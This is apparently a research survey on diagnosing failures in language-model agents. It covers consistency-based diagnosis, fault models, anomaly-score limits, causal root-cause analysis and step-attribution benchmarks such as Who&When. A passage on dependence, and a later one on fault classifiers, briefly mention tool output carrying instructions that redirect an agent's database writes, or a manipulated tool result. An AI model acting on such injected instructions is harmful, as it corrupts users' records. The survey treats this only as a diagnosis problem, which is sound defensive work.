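| Observation | {L} predicts | {X} predicts | {T, D} predicts | Expected entropy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price in the lookup result | €50 | €40 | €40 | 0.07 bits |
| Price that X passed on | €50 | €50 | €40 | 0.99 bits |

The lookup result is much the better choice, because it separates the two likely diagnoses. Suppose it shows €40. L did its job in this run, so it drops out of both conflicts, leaving {X, T} and {X, D}. The minimal diagnoses are now {X} and {T, D}, with prior odds of

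(0.02 × 0.98 × 0.98) / (0.98 × 0.02 × 0.02) = 49

to 1 in favour of {X}. De Kleer and Williams suggest stopping when the probability of one diagnosis approaches a threshold such as 0.9. Between these two, {X} has 98%, although an investigator with the log open would probably check the price that X passed on as well.

An agent's run is often like a chain, with each step using the result of the one before. De Kleer and Williams analyse a chain of four inverters (components that turn 0 into 1 and 1 into 0). If only the input is known, the best place to measure is the end of the chain, because a fault anywhere is likely to show there. If the output is wrong and all the inverters are equally suspect, the middle is the best place to measure next. A component that is more likely to fail can shift the best point towards itself. In a twelve-step run with a wrong result, the first step to check would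 be around step six, unless an earlier step is known to be unreliable.

This procedure looks only one observation ahead. In *A Generally Applicable, Highly Scalable Measurement Computation and Optimization Approach*, Rodler, Schmid and Schekotihin (2017) explain that finding the best sequence of observations is NP-complete, so it can become infeasible for large systems, while one-step methods often come close to the best result. They also account for the resources each observation requires. For an agent, these vary a great deal. Reading a log entry takes almost none, while asking the customer what they ordered takes time.

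An unexpected value can rule out every current diagnosis. Suppose that, after confirming the lookup result, the investigator finds that X passed on a price of €45, which no diagnosis predicted. X must have misread €40, T must have multiplied wrongly (three times €45 is €135), and D must have stored the wrong unit price. The only diagnosis is now {X, T, D}. Reiter proves more generally that if every current diagnosis makes a prediction about the observation, any new diagnosis contains all the faults of one that the observation ruled out, plus at least one more. A new diagnosis therefore always involves more than one fault, so someone who is sure that only one part is broken can safely narrow the list by elimination.

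Reiter left open whether a program could reuse its search tree after each observation instead of building a new one. Rodler (2020) answered this in *DynamicHS* with an algorithm that keeps the tree and updates it. On 20 real diagnosis problems from knowledge-based systems, the algorithm took less time than Reiter's method in 96% of sessions.

### What the division into parts adds

The four rules in the order-change diagnosis describe only how L, X, T and D behave when they work, and de Kleer and Williams state that their method needs no fault models. The method resembles a one-class detector, which learns only from correct behaviour. Unlike the detector, it makes a separate assumption for each part, so the investigator can withdraw one while keeping the rest.

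Suppose we instead described the whole agent as a single component A, with one rule: if A is normal, the stored total is €120. The total of €150 contradicts that rule. The only conflict is {A} and the only diagnosis is {A}, so we learn only that the agent is faulty, which we already knew.

A learned model can also have separate assumptions. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (Tematelewo, 2024) combines learned models with consistency-based diagnosis to find blocked rain gauges in weather station networks. A blocked gauge reports zero rainfall, which is also the most common correct reading, so the failure is silent, much like an agent failure that produces a normal-looking reply.

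One of Tematelewo's methods fits a joint Gaussian distribution to past readings from the whole network. The model can then predict what gauge i should report from the readings of its neighbours. Let F be the predicted probability of a reading no higher than the one observed. The method computes

p = 2 min(F, 1 − F)

which is small when the reading is surprisingly low or high. Tematelewo calls the reading α-consistent if p is at least a chosen threshold α. This replaces logical contradiction with statistical improbability. An inconsistent reading doesn't prove that gauge i is blocked, because a faulty neighbour could have spoiled the prediction. It indicates that gauge i or at least one of the neighbours is faulty, so the group plays the role of a conflict. The method then looks for a set of gauges whose removal would make the remaining readings consistent.

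This works because the Gaussian model can leave out any gauge and still make predictions from the others. Two of Tematelewo's methods, one based on this Gaussian model and the other on kernel regression (which estimates a reading from those of similar stations), detected clusters of blocked gauges better than existing methods. Clusters are hard to detect because blocked neighbours give similar readings. The approach depends on neighbouring gauges measuring related amounts of rain, whereas the components of the order-change agent do different jobs. The log contains no second reading of the price to check X against unless the operator arranges for one.

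### When a broken part can do anything

A model that describes only correct behaviour can allow physically absurd diagnoses. Peter Struss and Oskar Dressler illustrated this in 1989 with a battery that powers three bulbs in parallel. Bulbs B1 and B2 are dark and B3 is lit, so an electrician would conclude that B1 and B2 have burned out.

Leaving the wires aside, suppose the description says that a normal battery S supplies power and that a normal bulb is lit exactly when it has power. If S and B1 were both normal, B1 would be lit, but it is dark. So {S, B1} is a conflict, and so is {S, B2} for the same reason. If B3 is normal, there must be power, because B3 is lit. A normal B1 or B2 would then be lit too, so {B1, B3} and {B2, B3} are also conflicts. The four conflicts have two minimal hitting sets, {B1, B2} and {S, B3}. The first is the electrician's answer. In the second, the battery is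 dead and B3 has a fault that makes it shine without power.

The description doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't restrict what a broken bulb can do. Prior probabilities don't distinguish the two diagnoses either if all four components are equally likely to fail, because each diagnosis contains two faults.

The remedy is a fault model, a description of how a component behaves when it is broken. The example needs only one rule, that a broken bulb is dark. *Diagnostic reasoning with A-Prolog*, by Balduccini and Gelfond, includes this rule in its description of a similar circuit. B3 is lit, so it cannot be broken, and the battery must be supplying power. B1 and B2 must therefore be faulty.

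Tematelewo points out that fault models take a long time to write and debug, and that a method that relies on them cannot diagnose a fault nobody anticipated. Fault models also make the set of diagnoses harder to summarise. Without them, adding faulty components to a diagnosis always gives another possible explanation, so, as Rodler notes, the minimal diagnoses represent all the others. With the rule about broken bulbs, however, {B1, B2} is possible but {B1, B2, B3} is not, because B3 is lit.

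Reiter's notation allows a compromise. In one of his examples, a faulty resistor is normally either open or shorted, and a second abnormality condition covers resistors that fail in some other way. If past failures of D were all missing or duplicate writes, the order-change shop could likewise write a fault model in which D normally fails in one of those two ways. A wrong unit price would then count against {T, D} without excluding it. A strict rule would exclude {T, D} and mislead the investigator the first time D corrupted a number.

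### Systems that change over time

In a simple circuit like the multipliers and adders, a component is either faulty or healthy for the whole diagnosis, but an agent's component may run many times and fail only once. The simplest way to represent this is to treat each use as a separate component. If the agent reads a value at steps 2, 6 and 9, the description has components X₂, X₆ and X₉, and the diagnosis {X₆} means that only the read at step 6 failed.

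This works less neatly when faults can repeat without limit or when their order matters. Grastien, Haslum and Thiébaux (2023), in *A More General Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, extend Reiter's theory to these cases. In their theory, a diagnosis can be a set of components, a collection in which the same fault occurs several times, or a sequence of faults. The investigator specifies which diagnoses are preferable, such as those with fewer faults, and the search looks for the most preferred ones that fit the observations. Conflicts still let the search skip large groups of diagnoses at once. But there can be infinitely many sequences of faults, so the search is sure to finish only under certain conditions, which the paper states.

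One of their examples, from employment records, resembles an agent's log. A worker starts a full-time, fixed-term job and then leaves it. The next two entries record a change to the terms of that job and a second departure from it, which breaks the rules for valid records. One minimal explanation is that the change of terms should have been a new start with the same employer. Another is that the first departure never happened and the later entries give the wrong type of job. The record alone is not enough to tell which explanation is correct, so a person has to choose one or investigate further.

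Earlier methods for such systems, which followed work by Sampath and colleagues in 1995, reconstructed the sequences of events that could have produced the observations, but the number of sequences can grow exponentially. Grastien and colleagues instead test explanations directly. Their program solved problems from power networks and business records that earlier methods could not solve.

The cause may also be an event that the agent never observed. Balduccini and Gelfond describe an agent that closes a switch to light a bulb but finds the bulb dark. In their circuit, either the bulb has broken or a power surge has damaged the relay that feeds it. The program compares the recorded history with the rules and looks for unobserved events that would explain the difference. In the shop, another employee might have changed the lamp's price between the agent's lookup and its write, in which case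 none of the four components would be at fault.

### Applying the method to language-model agents

The evidence that consistency-based diagnosis works comes from systems such as circuits, knowledge bases and weather stations. It is less clear whether it would work for language-model agents, because they don't meet its assumptions as easily.

Nobody has a complete specification of what a language model should produce. The shop can state exactly what a database lookup should return, and T is ordinary multiplication. But if the agent also has to summarise a customer's complaint, many summaries would be acceptable, and a rule requiring one wording would produce false conflicts.

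A partial rule can still be useful. For X, an operator might require only that the price it passes on appear somewhere in the lookup result. If the log shows a lookup result with €40 and a reading of €50, the rule immediately identifies X as faulty. It would miss X picking the wrong one of two listed prices. A weak but true rule leads to fewer conflicts and longer lists of suspects, but it does not wrongly identify a healthy component as faulty. An operator can write such rules by hand or have a program synthesise them for agent traces.

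The operator doesn't have to describe the whole agent before diagnosing one fault. Wassermann's *Local Diagnosis* gives a method that follows the connections from an observation and retrieves only the relevant part of the description. In an example with 11 components, it retrieves three and finds the two single-fault diagnoses. The method saves the most work for agents with many tools, but it doesn't supply rules that are missing from the relevant part.

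A specification can also be wrong. For troubleshooting, De Kleer and Williams assume that the model is correct and that any discrepancy comes from a malfunction. Suppose the shop raised the lamp's price to €50 and told the agent to use the new price, but nobody updated the database or the rule for X. The total of €150 is then correct, but the method would still look for a faulty component. One remedy is to add the rule itself to the list of possible faults. If R stands for "the rule about prices is up to date", the conflicts after the lookup check become {X, T, R} and {X, D, R}, and {R} is added to the diagnoses. The operator then has a reason to check the rule before changing the agent.

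A second difficulty is that language models can give different outputs for the same input. De Kleer and Williams exclude components that fail intermittently, and Rodler and colleagues assume that each component, whether correct or faulty, behaves reproducibly throughout the diagnosis. If that held for X, running it again on the same lookup result and getting €40 would show that it had not misread the price. If X misreads prices at random, with the same probability each time, a correct second reading is no evidence about the first, and the odds for {X} remain 49 to 1.

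For a single failed run, the operator can avoid much of this problem by working from the log instead of running the agent again. The price that X passed on is fixed in the log, however X would behave next time. Reading the log changes nothing, whereas running D again might change the order a second time. This works only if the log contains the values passed between components. To find out whether X is unreliable in general, the operator needs many runs and a method that allows for occasional failures. Kuhn, de Kleer and Liu extend the approach to such failures in *Online Model-based Diagnosis for Multiple, Intermittent and Interaction Faults*, for systems such as printers and manufacturing lines. Gonzalez-Sanchez, Abreu and colleagues do so for software in *Spectrum-Based Sequential Diagnosis*, with a program that chooses which test to run next and can handle several intermittent faults.

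The hardest assumption to defend is independence. One language model may do the work of X, T and D, so a single weakness, such as confusion about currencies, could affect all three. The odds of 49 to 1 rely on two independent faults rarely occurring together. Suppose X is an ordinary program, but one language model both computes the total and fills in the database entry. T and D each still fail with probability 0.02, but when one fails, the other fails half the time. The odds in favour of {X} are then about 2 to 1 instead of 49 to 1, so an operator who relied on the original figure would be far too confident that X was the cause.

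Reiter's rules can represent a fault in one component causing a fault in another. Estimating how often this happens is harder, and de Kleer and Williams warn that an extension to dependent faults would need voluminous data. An operator without such data could merge the components that share a model. In the original agent, if X, T and D all belong to one component M, the lookup check leaves {M} as the only diagnosis. That diagnosis is probably true, but it doesn't identify which step to correct. The operator could instead keep X, T and D separate and add to the rule for each the assumption that the shared model is sound. The diagnoses are then {X}, {T, D} and the shared model itself, and the operator can compare the agent's other runs to see whether errors of the same kind occur together.

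Dependence can also come through the text that the agent reads. Reiter's theory requires a fixed list of components, and he acknowledges that it cannot handle bridge faults, in which current flows between parts of a circuit that should not be connected. A lookup result containing an instruction that changes how the agent later writes to the database is a similar fault. The shop's description lists only a price and a total as inputs to D, so it has no rule for text from L that reaches D by another route. The operator could add that route to the description, or design the agent so that D accepts only two numbers and a program outside the language model does the multiplication. The second change makes the agent easier to diagnose, because T no longer shares a model with X and the description of D matches what D can receive.

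## Why a deviation from normal does not identify its cause

A detector learned from healthy runs has no separate description of each part, and its score does not identify the cause of a failure. A very high score might point to the database if a failing database usually makes a run look stranger than a change of prompt does, but nobody can learn from healthy runs whether this is true.

1. A learned nominal model gives P(x | healthy), the probability of an observation x when nothing is wrong.
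2. To rank the possible causes of x, an investigator needs P(x | c), the probability of x under each cause c, and P(c), the probability of that cause before anyone looked at the run.
3. In healthy runs, none of these causes was at work, so training on them supplies neither quantity.

The score alone therefore cannot rank causes. The second premise comes from Bayes' rule:

P(c | x) = P(x | c) P(c) / P(x)

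P(x) is the same for every cause, so only the two terms in the numerator affect the ranking.

Suppose two companies have agents that behave identically when healthy. Slow steps usually come from an overloaded database at one company, and from a new version of the language model that writes longer replies at the other. Detectors trained on healthy runs would be the same at both companies and would give a slow run the same score. Because the most likely cause differs, no single rule for inferring the cause from the score could be right at both.

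### One alarm with three possible causes

Suppose the order-change shop knows that something has gone wrong or changed in a run, and that there are three possible causes: a change to the deployment, such as a new model version; a faulty tool; or corrupted content returned by a tool, such as a wrong price in the right format. The shop also knows how common each cause is and how often each one sets off the monitor.

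| Cause | Prior | Probability of an alarm | Prior × probability | Probability after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed deployment | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 66% |
| Tool fault | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 33% |
| Corrupted content | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1% |

A changed deployment and a tool fault are equally likely to set off the monitor when they occur, so the alarm isn't evidence for one over the other. A changed deployment was twice as likely as a tool fault before the alarm, and it is still twice as likely afterwards. The operator would do just as well to start with the more common cause, as they would have without the alarm.

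The alarm does reduce the probability of corrupted content from 10% to 1%. But the shop can conclude this only because it has learned, from runs with corrupted content, that the monitor rarely raises an alarm on them. By the same figures, half of the affected runs that raise no alarm have corrupted content.

To separate the two leading causes, the operator needs an observation that is much more probable under one than the other. Suppose the operator sends the tool a fixed test query whose chance of failing depends only on whether the tool is faulty. The query fails 80% of the time when the tool is faulty and 5% of the time otherwise. If it fails, the probability of a tool fault rises from 33% to 89%. This test can separate the causes when the alarm could not, but only because someone already knew how a faulty tool responds to it.

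Different causes can raise the same anomaly score. In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 1,028 normal simulated runs in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into a slot. The model predicts the next camera image and the position of the robot's arm, and its uncertainty serves as the anomaly score. They then caused failures in four ways: turning the blue block orange, turning it green, halving its friction and removing its friction. Scores were generally higher than normal in all four cases. An engineer would respond differently to a recoloured block and a slippery one, but a high score doesn't show which one caused it. One change may typically produce higher scores than another, but finding that out requires runs with each change.

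### Which variable is at fault?

An investigator could instead break the score down and look for the measurement that contributes most to it. Process-monitoring engineers in factories and chemical plants have long done this with contribution plots. They apply principal component analysis (PCA) to healthy data to find the directions in which the measurements normally vary together. The part of a new observation that lies outside those directions is its residual, and each measurement's contribution is the square of its entry in the residual.

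This can fail with only two variables. Suppose two clocks time the same database lookup, and we rescale their readings so that the average is zero and ordinary variation is about one. Healthy readings lie close to the line through (1, 1), because the clocks agree. Now the first clock reads too high by f, which gives the observation (f, 0). The nearest point on the healthy line is (f/2, f/2), so the residual is

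(f, 0) − (f/2, f/2) = (f/2, −f/2)

Both clocks contribute f²/4, although only the first is faulty. If the second clock had instead read too low by f, the observation would be (0, −f) but the residual would still be (f/2, −f/2), so no method that uses only the residual can tell the two faults apart.

Process engineers use the term "smearing" for this spread of a fault into the contributions of healthy variables. Smearing can give a healthy variable the largest contribution, as well as produce ties. *Reconstruction-based Contribution for Process Monitoring* (Alcala and Qin, 2008) gives an example with three variables whose residual always points in one direction. If the squared weights of the variables in that direction are, say, 0.64, 0.25 and 0.11, a fault in the third variable produces contributions in the same proportions. The first variable's contribution is then almost six times that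 of the faulty one. A larger fault doesn't change this ratio, because all three contributions grow by the same factor.

Their remedy is to ask how much of the residual would disappear if the investigator could change one variable freely. For variable i, this reconstruction-based contribution is

RBCᵢ = rᵢ² / cᵢᵢ

where rᵢ is the variable's entry in the residual and cᵢᵢ is the fraction of a change in that variable that stays in its own residual. Alcala and Qin prove that if a fault shifts a single variable and is large enough to swamp normal variation, no other variable has a larger reconstruction-based contribution than the faulty one. The theorem still allows ties. In the clock example, both values are f²/2, because correcting either clock removes the whole residual. In the three-variable example, all three values are equal, so the method removes the wrong answer without supplying the right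 one.

To break the tie, Alcala and Qin use a combined index, which also measures how far an observation lies along the healthy direction. If f is 4, either the lookup took an average time and the first clock is wrong, or the lookup took a very unusual time and the second clock is wrong. Average lookups are much more common, so the combined index favours the first explanation. When one variable has a large fault, that variable always has the highest reconstruction-based contribution to the combined index.

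Alcala and Qin also simulated 2,000 faults in a system with six variables. Among faults detected from the residual, ordinary contributions identified the right variable in 78.3% of cases and reconstruction-based contributions in 90.9%. With the combined index used for both detection and diagnosis, the rates were 97.0% and 99.0%.

These results are good, but every simulated fault changed only one of the six variables. Agent failures usually change several at once. A database timeout, for example, can change the latency, the error flag, the returned text and the agent's next action. The formula can handle a fault that affects several variables, but someone has to specify the pattern it produces, and healthy runs don't contain that pattern. The extensions to nonlinear models are closer to the detectors used for agents, but according to *ABIGX* (2023), most of them still consider each variable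 independently, with less attention to the connections between variables.

Contribution methods remain in use. *Statistical Process Monitoring of Functional Linear Models* (2026) sets a threshold for each component's contribution and flags as responsible any component that exceeds it. Alcala and Qin caution against using such thresholds to identify the cause, even with their own method, because smearing can also push healthy variables over their thresholds.

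### When a faulty run looks probable

A monitor does not always rate a faulty run as improbable, although we have assumed so far that it does. For example, a model that scores each reading separately would rate the zeros from Tematelewo's blocked rain gauges as highly normal.

Image models can assign high probability densities to images that look nothing like their training data. After training on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, the generative model Glow assigns higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to its own training images. In one test cited in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026), the house number had the higher density in about 94% of pairs with a CIFAR-10 image. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) suggests that such models capture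 an image's low-level statistics more than its meaning.

Researchers disagree about the reason. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute the problem to errors in the fitted models. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that a model with no errors could still fail, because density depends on how we choose to represent the data.

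Whether a step's latency looks abnormal can depend on the scale used to measure it. Suppose 40% of healthy steps take between one and two seconds and 60% take between eight and sixteen. Measured per second, the average density is 0.4 for the fast steps and 0.075 for the slow ones, so the slow steps look less normal. On a logarithmic scale, each range covers one doubling, so the average density per doubling is 0.4 for the fast steps and 0.6 for the slow ones, and the fast steps look less normal. Both scales contain the same information, but an operator who flags low-density steps would get different alarms from them. Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of representation can produce almost any ranking of the observations. If we replace each latency with its percentile among healthy latencies, every value has the same density, so density no longer ranks them.

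The dispute partly reflects different assumptions. According to Le Lan and Dinh, Zhang and colleagues assume that normal and anomalous data never overlap. Le Lan and Dinh allow for anomalies that a healthy system could also produce. Their assumption seems closer to the situation with agents, because an agent that stops early can appear to have succeeded. But Le Lan and Dinh agree with the result that matters most here, Zhang and colleagues' proof that no method can guarantee better results than chance without assumptions about which anomalies to look for.

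Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, use Bayes' rule to reach a similar conclusion. The probability that x is anomalous depends on the ratio p(x | anomalous) / p(x), and a model of normal data supplies only the denominator. In their example, normal values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and anomalous values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The values 2 and −2 have the same density under the normal model, but 2 is about seven times as probable under the anomalous curve as under the normal one, while −2 is about 400 times less probable. Ranking values by how improbable they are under the normal model gives an AUROC of 0.86, while ranking larger values as more suspicious gives 0.92. The second ranking requires knowing that anomalies tend to be high, which cannot be learned from the normal data. This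 is the same gap as in the second premise, with all the causes grouped together as "anomalous".

A more accurate model of normal behaviour may be a worse detector. When Li and colleagues deliberately made their model of an image classifier's internal features less accurate, detection improved steadily. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports that partly trained models perform at least as well as fully trained ones at detection, and mostly better. Collecting more healthy runs can give an operator a more accurate model of healthy behaviour without making failures easier to detect.

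Most proposed remedies add some information about anomalies or about which differences matter. Le Lan and Dinh favour comparing the normal density with a background density, because the choice of scale then cancels out, but somebody has to guess the background. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) uses a separate measure of similarity to compare each input with a store of normal examples, then distorts less similar inputs more strongly, which lowers their likelihood. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) adds no such information, and treats an input as suspicious when its density is either unusually low or unusually high. With 43 independent features, for example, a step that is exactly average in every feature has the highest possible density, yet real steps are almost never like that. Le Lan and Dinh show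 that this test also depends on the representation.

Kim, Phee and Yoon think the problem is much smaller outside images. The density model they tested on 47 tabular datasets had the highest average AUROC of the 14 methods they compared, at 0.858. They attribute this to tables having fewer features than images, usually under 100, and weaker correlations between those features. However, their definition of failure is generous, because they count the model as failing only if most other methods do clearly better. On one dataset, the model ranked anomalies worse than chance, which would make it useless to an operator as a monitor, but this didn't count as a failure because many other methods also did worse than chance.

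Dubey's monitor uses 43 telemetry features, which is within the range where Kim and colleagues found density models reliable, but the 4,096 activations that Naagarajan and Streif record at each step are outside it. On four collections of text converted to embeddings, the density model's AUROC ranged from 0.50 to 0.76, so there is less reason to trust a monitor that relies on what an agent writes. The theorems rule out a general guarantee, but neither they nor these experiments show that a given monitor will fail, so an operator has to test the monitor on actual failures.

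### Splitting the score by part

Scoring each channel separately, instead of reducing a run to a single score, helps identify a cause when different causes affect different channels, but they often affect the same ones. Dubey's monitor, for example, could report whether the text, uncertainty or action channel crossed the threshold. But a faulty tool changes both the text, through its error messages, and the actions, through the agent's retries, and a new model version can also change both. In the robot experiment, even with separate scores for camera images and arm positions, a change in either colour or friction could affect the image score, because a slippery block also moves differently in the images.

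Scoring each component's output given its inputs is more useful. In the faulty order, the reading component passed on a price of €50, and the total component produced €150. If three lamps usually total €120, a detector that checks each value separately may flag both the price and the total. A detector that has learned how the total depends on price and quantity does not flag the total, because three times €50 is €150. It can learn that relationship from healthy runs alone, but the operator has to divide the agent into components and specify which values each one receives. The resulting model has the same structure as the one in consistency-based diagnosis, with learned relationships in place of written rules.

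### Causal models learned from healthy runs

The strongest objection to the third premise is that causal models can rank causes without any examples of faults. A causal model is a graph with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects, plus a rule for how each variable depends on its direct causes. *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers* (2019) gives each variable an outlier score conditional on its direct causes, so a variable that is unusual only because its causes are unusual gets a low score. The method can also divide the outlier score of one variable, such as total running time, among its direct and indirect causes.

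Suppose a healthy lookup takes 2 seconds on average and the rest of the step takes 3 seconds, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds, and the two vary independently. In one run, the lookup takes 6 seconds and the whole step takes 9. Both times are very unusual. But the rest of the step took 3 seconds, its average, so the lookup accounts for the whole delay.

This conclusion depends on the assumption that lookup time affects step time. If the times follow bell curves, a model in which step time affects lookup time fits the healthy data equally well. The two models give the same overall distance from normal but divide it differently, as the following table shows in standard deviations.

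| Assumed direction | Deviation of lookup time | Deviation of step time | Overall distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup time affects step time | 8.0 | 0.0 | 8.0 |
| Step time affects lookup time | 5.7 | 5.7 | 8.0 |

Under the wrong model, both parts appear faulty. No amount of healthy data of this kind could show which model is right, because both models describe the same distribution. We know the right direction only because we know that the lookup is part of the step. The 2019 paper also states that it does not solve how to find the graph.

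Even with the right graph, a causal method needs an assumption about faults. *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs* (2025) assumes that, apart from the root causes, every relationship in the system still holds as it did in normal operation. Its method can then find root causes from a single anomalous observation without knowing the graph, provided the relationships are linear and the graph is sparse enough. Without the assumption about faults, every variable could be a root cause. The missing fault probabilities therefore come from a rule that a broken part can do anything while the others continue as before. The third premise still holds, because that rule doesn't come from the healthy runs.

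Methods for finding the cause of an anomaly rely on assumptions that can fail. *Score-based Integrated Gradient for Root Cause Explanations of Outliers* (2026) requires a graph without cycles, no hidden common causes and independent random variation in each variable. If an unmeasured network problem slows down both a database and a payment service, such a method may treat the slowdowns as two separate faults. In *Root Cause Explanation of Outliers under Noisy Mechanisms* (2023), Nguyen, Tran and colleagues point out that earlier methods attribute anomalies only to variables, and they add the connections between variables to the list of possible causes. In simulations, the method in *Causal-discovery-based root-cause analysis and its application in time-series prediction error diagnosis* (2024) tended to select the wrong variable when the fault was small compared with the influence of another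 variable.

The closest large-scale application is in cloud software made of microservices, many small programs that call one another. *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* (2026) describes one method that builds a causal graph from measurements and another that builds one from expert knowledge. It also warns that nobody has established whether such methods still find the cause when they rely on imprecise output from an anomaly detector.

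The order of steps in an agent's log gives part of the causal graph, since a later step cannot affect an earlier one. The rest is harder to determine because a language model may read the whole conversation before each action, so almost any earlier step could affect that action and the graph is far from sparse. A microservice, by contrast, often has a recorded list of the services it calls. When several components share a language model, a change to that model also breaks the assumption that everything else stays normal.

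Where the assumptions hold, a causal model can rank the agent's parts, but not the different causes that act on the same part. A lookup may take 6 seconds because the database is overloaded or because another program has locked the record. The lookup gets the same score in either case, but the operator needs to know which cause is responsible to fix the delay.

### Examples of past faults

An operator with labelled records of past failures can estimate P(x | c), the probability of measurements x given cause c. With logs from a hundred tool faults and a hundred model updates, the shop can measure how each affects latency, errors and wording, and compare a new run with both. This fully answers the missing-likelihood argument for the recorded causes if their telemetry differs, but more labels don't help distinguish causes that produce the same measurements.

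The labels also need to reflect how common each cause is in deployment. Test collections often contain failures that researchers injected in equal numbers. If the order-change shop took its priors from such a collection, each of its three causes would have a prior of one third. After an alarm, a changed deployment and a tool fault would each have a probability of 47%, instead of 66% and 33%. The shop would have no reason to check the deployment first, although a changed deployment is twice as likely as a tool fault to be the cause.

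New kinds of fault are harder to diagnose. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier to recognise keyboards and porcupines, and used cups and skyscrapers as training examples for an "unknown" class. The classifier correctly treated bottles and cans as unknown because they resemble cups, but it did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes. Similarly, if the shop has labelled only timeouts and model updates, its fault classifier may confidently label a manipulated tool result as one of those two, or let it pass as healthy. The operator can keep the nominal detector alongside the classifier to catch some unfamiliar runs, but will again have no fault probabilities for ranking their causes.

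## Which step caused the failure?

Anomaly scores might help an operator decide where to look in a failed run, even if they can't explain the failure. If a monitor scores every step, the operator could start with the most anomalous one instead of reading the whole log. Whether this works depends on which step counts as the right one to flag, and researchers define that in at least four ways.

### Four definitions of the responsible step

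Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define a decisive error by a thought experiment. Take a failed run, replace the action at step t with a correct one, leave the earlier steps as they were, and let the later steps follow from the correction. If the run now succeeds, the error at step t was decisive. If this is true of several steps, the earliest is the answer:

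t* = min {t : correcting step t makes the run succeed}

AgentRx, a system that checks runs against explicit constraints, looks for the first failure from which the agent did not recover. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) chooses the earliest step after which failure is inevitable, taking into account each component's job. If one component makes up a fact and another is responsible for checking facts, the run can still succeed until the checker misses the error, so the paper attributes the failure to the checker's step.

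Yeh and colleagues may label several steps in one failed run. They label every step that was an error given what came before it, that the agent did not later correct, and that contributed to the failure. Correcting only one of these steps may not make the run succeed.

All four definitions can give different answers for the same run. Suppose the order-change shop adds a component that checks the figures before the agent stores them, and a customer again wants three lamps at €40 each.

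| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The agent searches by the customer's name, although its instructions say to use the order number. The result lists two orders, one for €40 lamps and one for €50 lamps. |
| 2 | The agent notices that there are two orders and selects the right one. |
| 3 | The agent copies the price from the other order, €50. |
| 4 | The agent enters €50 in a calculator and gets a total of €150. |
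| 5 | The checking component reports that the price matches the order, which is false. |
| 6 | The agent stores three lamps and €150. |

Suppose also that a search by order number would have returned only the right order, and that the agent would then have read the price correctly.

| Definition | Responsible step | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest step whose correction would rescue the run | 1 | With the right search, the agent would never have seen the €50 price. |
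| First unrecovered failure | 3 | The agent recovered from the poor search at step 2, but not from the misread price. |
| Earliest step after which failure is inevitable | 5 | Until then, the checker could have caught the wrong price. |
| Set of contributing steps | 3, 4, 5 and 6 | Each contains a false statement or gives a tool a wrong value, and the agent corrected none of them. |

Any of these answers could help an engineer improve the shop's agent, for instance by making the search tool reject names or giving the checker a stricter rule. But a program that always found the first unrecovered failure would be wrong about this run under the other two single-step definitions, so accuracies measured under different definitions can't be compared.

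Zhang and colleagues' definition can be read in two ways. They write that the actions after the corrected step are adjusted "to ensure correctness". *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same benchmark but describes the agent as running again from the corrected step, in which case it could make further mistakes. Suppose an agent misreads a price and later, independently, enters the wrong delivery address. If the later steps are all made correct, the misread price is decisive. If the agent runs again and repeats the address error, correcting either error alone would not make the run succeed, so there is no decisive step. Runs with several errors are common in at least one collection, TRAIL, where Naagarajan and Streif count more than one labelled error in 81% of 143 runs.

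People usually apply these definitions by reading logs, without rerunning the agent. Three experts spent 84 hours in total labelling 184 failures for Zhang and colleagues, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. Chen and colleagues measured agreement between their annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Before discussion, alpha was 0.72 for the responsible component and 0.64 for the step.

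### Progress on Who&When

The 184 failures make up Who&When, the benchmark that most later work on this problem uses. In 126 of them, a program had assembled a team of agents for the task. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a team of five agents that people designed. The Magentic-One runs average 52 steps, compared with 9 for the others.

Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of using a language model to find the error in a log. They showed it the whole log at once, showed it one step at a time, or repeatedly asked it which half of the log contained the error. Their best accuracy in 2025 was 53.5% for identifying the agent at fault and 14.2% for identifying the step, which are the figures Dubey cites. On the hand-crafted runs, the best accuracy for the step was under 9%.

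Newer methods do much better, but it isn't clear which is best. RAFFLES, which relies on a language model's reasoning, has a published step accuracy of 51.6% on the algorithm-generated runs. Jin and colleagues report 45.4% for ReCast on those runs and 33.3% on the hand-crafted ones, but don't compare it with RAFFLES. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, claim to beat the previous best by 4.4 percentage points on the algorithm-generated runs and 3.5 on the hand-crafted ones. The best methods therefore find the labelled step in about half of the short, algorithm-generated runs and a third of the long, hand-crafted ones.

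Part of the remaining error comes from the benchmark, Who&When, which records what agents wrote but not the inputs they received. Chen and colleagues estimate that a developer could not reliably identify the responsible step in at least 21% of its failures. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failures with full inputs. When they removed the inputs and each agent's configuration details, one method's step accuracy fell from 30% to 17%. Operators who want to diagnose failures should therefore log each component's inputs as well as its outputs.

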